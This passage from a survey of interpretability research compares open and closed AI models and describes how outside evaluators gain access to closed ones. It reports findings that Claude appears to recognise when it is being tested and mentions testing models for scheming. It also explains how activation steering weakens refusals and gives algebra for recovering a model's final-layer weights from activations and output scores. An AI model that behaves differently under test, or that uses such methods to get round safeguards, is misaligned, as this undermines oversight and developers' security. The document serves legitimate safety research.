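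The J-lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens on two old, small models. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it did about as well at one of 23 layers and worse at the rest. The author, a self-described beginner, fitted the J-lens on at most 150 texts. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2, and the test measured how well each lens predicts upcoming words, not whether it finds unspoken concepts. The result is still a reason not to assume that a method developed on a large model will work on a small one.

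Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* also reports that small models are easy to push too far when swapping concepts. It offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### Moving a tool from one model family to another

A more direct test is to apply a tool built for one model to the internals of another. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* did this with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B. The author ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through both models and fitted a linear map from Qwen's layer 20 activations to Gemma's layer 41 activations. The author then used the map to convert the directions of 45 latents from a Qwen dictionary, and had Gemma's verbalizer describe them.

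Gemma's description of a latent was usually much closer to the Qwen verbalizer's description of the same latent than to the verbalizer's descriptions of other latents. The average difference was 0.21 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. But Gemma's description sometimes changed the meaning. For example, it described a latent for food preparation as one for preparing mushrooms, and nobody could have detected the error from that description alone.

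The study compares one pair of models, and its author works outside the field. The result suggests that two companies' models organise concepts in similar ways, but it cannot help outsiders study a closed model because fitting the map requires activations from both models.

### Why a closed model might differ

Size is the most obvious difference between open and closed models, and rhyming poems show how it can matter. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and found latents for "rabbit" active before it began the next line. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find it again in the larger Claude Opus 4.6. When a volunteer trained an NLA for a Qwen model with about 1.5 billion parameters, Neuronpedia could not reproduce the result. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or its NLA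 may be too weak to detect the planning.

Even two Claude models responded differently to the same experiment. The team edited the NLA's description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and put it into the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently changed its rhyme to "mouse", but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Adding only the difference between the edited and original activations worked on Opus 4.6 about half the time. The team suspects that the plan matters most at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, or is spread over several tokens.

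Larger models can also do more reasoning before they write anything. The reviewer of the Jacobian lens paper expects this to continue, and Anthropic has already reported it for its recent models. A mechanism that takes several written steps in an open model may therefore happen entirely inside a stronger closed one. Mechanisms found inside a small model are less of a problem, since they will often still exist in a larger one, though they may no longer determine the answer.

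Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, differs between companies and changes the model's internal representations. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model before and after post-training and found that reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message only in the post-trained version. An open model trained to have a different character may react differently to the same message, even if it represents the facts in much the same way.

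Architecture is harder to assess because developers of closed models publish little about it. Kimi K3's residual stream and attention already differ from those of the models researchers used to develop these methods. Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude and GPT are more like K3 or Llama, so they cannot choose the best open substitute.

### Which claims carry over

Methods carry over best. Researchers moved attribution graphs, NLAs and the Jacobian lens from Claude to open models with modest changes, and a method that works on models from several companies will probably work on another. They still have to check it on each new model, because the best layer, the steering strength and the error rate all change. An NLA's reliability on Gemma, for instance, is only a rough guide to its reliability on Claude.

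Some general mechanisms also appear in both open and closed models. Two-step recall appears in Claude and Gemma, and persona latents appear in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. An academic who finds a mechanism in several open families has good reason to expect it in a closed model, but this is a prediction until someone with access tests it. Finding a mechanism in only one open model is much weaker evidence, especially if the model is small.

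Claims about what a particular deployed model represents or intends do not carry over from open models to closed ones. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Studying Gemma or Qwen could not have revealed this problem, because its cause was in Anthropic's training data.

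The same is true of whether a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this belief in Claude on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate on an open model would describe only that model. Even for Claude, the percentage is hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that it rises and falls as expected when they steer the model or make the prompts more realistic, but they do not treat it as the probability that the model believes it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these checks show some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but this is a narrower claim than saying the description explains that state correctly.

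Some results may not hold even for the same closed model in a different setting. In one experiment, a prompt told Opus 4.6 that it would receive a reward for even numbers, and when a user then asked for an odd number, the model answered "42". Anthropic's researchers found that this answer depended on small details of the prompt and on sampling settings, and they could not reproduce it through the company's public interface.

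## How do outsiders get inside closed models?

Until recently, companies that asked outsiders to test a closed model usually let them send prompts and perhaps read the model's written reasoning, for days rather than weeks. As late as January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) reported that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

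Companies became more willing to give outsiders access after the security incidents of the summer. In September, the heads of several promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted the first groups. One group, from Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

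METR had started work inside Anthropic by 15 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

Under the publication terms quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR publishes its own assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified.

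Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The report gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

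Even the narrower October terms would harm interpretability papers, which depend on details of architecture. A reader cannot repeat a patching experiment without knowing how many layers the model has and which one the researchers changed.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership in which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

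On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, a nonprofit, can meet the second condition more easily than Accenture, which helps businesses deploy AI.

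### Goodfire and three others at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as outside assessors. Goodfire's role is the closest to interpretability research. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor and debug training runs from the inside, and to work on alignment.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the main audience for its work with Goodfire is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some findings during the collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

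Goodfire got this role after business talks. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

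Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of Goodfire's investors. If OpenAI can accept that, it evidently knows how to manage the risk of leaks to competitors. Few university groups could offer OpenAI a comparable commercial reason to manage that risk.

The other three assessors will study behaviour, training and monitoring. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample from checkpoints, read transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

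The table compares the terms of four arrangements whose conditions for publication are known.

| Outsider and host | Access and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, from October 2026 | METR's own reports, with redactions in fixed categories |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
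| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff, for four months | Two public reports, with confidential details redacted |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, and selected tests, for six weeks from early December 2026 | Its own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

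*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on each request for more access. In return, Transluce can publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, and the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive its unredacted findings.

### Government institutes and universities

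The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had better access than most outsiders, but mainly to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two bodies several versions of their safety classifiers, which block harmful requests and answers, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' scores. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The institute's published investigation of Mythos 5, described earlier, did not rely on activations.

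There is no confirmed public case of a university group reading activations from a closed frontier model. The assessors and possible assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI have named are companies and nonprofits, not universities. An unannounced collaboration could exist.

Academics have come closest to getting inside closed models through personal ties to a company. The outside reviewer of Anthropic's global workspace paper saw a draft but had to test its claims on Qwen, an open model. Two Anthropic fellows helped write the circuit-tracer library with the researchers who had led the work on Claude, but the published library runs on open models.

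An academic who takes a post inside a company can work on its models directly. But the company chooses the researcher and normally has a say in the project and in what the researcher publishes. Once the post ends, neither the researcher nor anyone else at the university can rerun the experiments.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common scale so that companies, evaluators and regulators can state exactly what access an evaluator had. The scale covers access to the model, information about the model, and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

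| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning on any data, responses of the safety filters | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, safety measures | Evaluation methods, settings used when the model runs | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal evaluation reports |
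| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Exceptional cases |

Activation patching and probing need Level 3 access. The paper's general taxonomy counts limited viewing of activations as "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box, but the list for Level 2 does not include it.

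Level 3 might suit a model whose capabilities have jumped sharply and whose release depends on the evaluation, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box work. One such tool is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor where two parties can combine a secret model with secret tests without seeing each other's data. These tools still need to become more efficient on large computations, and enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

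Charnock and colleagues argue that Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for companies today because existing legal and technical safeguards can handle its risks. They present Level 3 as experimental. They based the scale on public information, so companies may privately give more access than it implies.

### Running experiments on hosted closed weights

In July 2024, before the current pilots existed, NDIF's leader, David Bau, proposed another form of access. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) argued that developers need not choose between releasing weights and hiding them. He suggested that they could host closed models behind the interface that NDIF uses for open ones, so outsiders could experiment on the weights without receiving a copy.

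A hosted interface could serve many universities at once, whereas a company can embed only a few teams because each needs desks, laptops and months of negotiation. Another group with an account could also repeat a published experiment, as long as the model stayed online. Bau expects the interface to help with unanticipated problems too, because many independent researchers would be looking inside the model instead of a few auditors working through a fixed list.

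Bau envisages several hosting providers, so developers would not all have to trust the same one. Some would have special protection against theft, and others would be neutral third parties with no reason to compete with the model's owner. NDIF, the server funded by the National Science Foundation, would be the first neutral host and a pilot for commercial or regulatory versions. More than two years later, it still hosts only open-weight models.

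The current software would also need changes to serve closed models. NNsight downloads a model skeleton, which would reveal architecture that the developer considers secret, and the host would have to stop users from reading the parameters.

Verified-researcher programmes would address who gets an account. Charnock and colleagues list controls from other industries that would suit such a programme, including accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each role requires, staff screening, and logs of every operation. A developer could also open a model in stages, giving approved researchers access to activations before any release of weights. The stages that Thinking Machines suggested for riskier models do not go this far.

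### How much activations give away

Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access the riskiest kind because activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct the model. They cite a 2018 method for recovering the parameters of a network with one hidden layer from its gradients. They also cite a 2021 study that recovered the private last layer of a language model whose other layers were public, and a 2024 study in which Carlini and colleagues worked out the size of commercial models' internal vectors from output probabilities alone.

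Some algebra shows why so little access was enough. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ to give one score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

If the vocabulary had three tokens and $h$ had two numbers, every list of scores the model could produce would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. In a real model, $V$ is much larger than $d$, so the scores from many prompts span only $d$ directions, and an outsider can learn $d$ by counting them.

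Someone who can also see $h$ can recover $W$ itself, apart from a rescaling step, by solving a set of linear equations with $d$ independent activations and the matching scores. Llama-3.1-70B has activations of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. An outsider would need 8,192 activations, which take up about 134 megabytes, and about 2.1 gigabytes of scores. They would recover a matrix of 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the model.

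The other 98.5% is harder to recover because it sits behind dozens of nonlinear layers. Bau's reply also doesn't depend on how clever the attack is, because stolen weights have to leave the server in some form, so a limit on downloads limits the theft. In the example, the scores take up as many bytes as the matrix they reveal.

Interpretability experiments can run under a low download limit because the server does most of the computation. If 100 researchers could each download one gigabyte a month, they would need almost 16 months to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, even if they all conspired. But one gigabyte would hold about 70,000 of K3's residual stream vectors, and a probe trained on 5,000 examples at one layer needs about 72 megabytes.

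A download limit is a weaker defence against imitation than against theft of the weights, because an imitator needs fewer bytes than the weights contain. Rivals can already train a model on a stronger one's text, and activations would probably make better training material, since each token comes with thousands of numbers instead of a single word. But at a limit of 70,000 vectors a month, a single account would need more than 3,500 years to download the 3 billion that Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking.

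User privacy is a serious concern if the activations come from real conversations. The probes and natural language autoencoders described earlier can recover from one vector who did what to whom in a sentence, or what a passage is about. Activations from a private conversation therefore need as much protection as its text. But most interpretability experiments use prompts that researchers write themselves or take from public sources, and these contain no customer data. The exception is research on how deployed models are misused.

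### Trade secrets, misuse and staff time

Ordinary results would reveal some secrets even without an attack, because a paper on a closed model might need to state the number of layers, the size of the vectors or how the router picks experts. Contracts can restrict what researchers publish, but this makes their work harder to check. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols address this risk through conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

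Anyone who can edit activations can also weaken a model's safeguards, because a steering vector can make it refuse fewer requests. Giving a researcher this ability is similar to giving them a version of the model without safety training, which some evaluators already receive. Logs and approved accounts make misuse traceable but do not prevent it. A host could also limit editing to the most trusted users and let others only read activations, which is enough for probes.

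Outside access also takes staff time, because companies have to build the safeguards, negotiate terms and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using shared standards, so that the parties negotiate less each time. Part of the engineering already exists, since the laboratories run white-box experiments on their own models every day. But tools built for trusted employees, such as Anthropic's Garçon, are not necessarily safe to give to outsiders.

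Together, these objections support starting with hosted experiments, public prompts, small downloads and named users, but none of them is a good reason to refuse all activation access. Full access to weights and training data is much harder to justify for routine academic work, and most of the experiments described in this reference do not need it.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring roughly Level 1 access, which covers the least restricted versions of a model and their written reasoning. They think a company may also offer activations to reduce the chance that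 a model is hiding a capability, but doesn't have to. They accept that others may read the code differently.

Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It does not give academics a right to study a model on their own initiative.

The American pilots depend on companies' promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept its assessors. Altman's promise shrank by the time the contracts were ready, and another chief executive's could too.

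Reformers also have evaluation in mind, which is a narrower purpose than research. GovAI, a governance research group, recommends continuous assessments in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It gives priority to the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Allowing that time is sensible for a security flaw but has little bearing on a study of how a model represents grammar.

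An evaluator needs enough access to judge whether a particular system is safe, and can give the evidence to a board in confidence, whereas a scientist needs to choose the question, describe the method in full and let others repeat it. Someone who wanted to run Zhang and McCoy's linguist-and-actor experiment on Claude would not qualify for Level 3 access, because the conditions for it concern dangerous capabilities and release decisions. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, and it is supporting efforts to widen access for other researchers.
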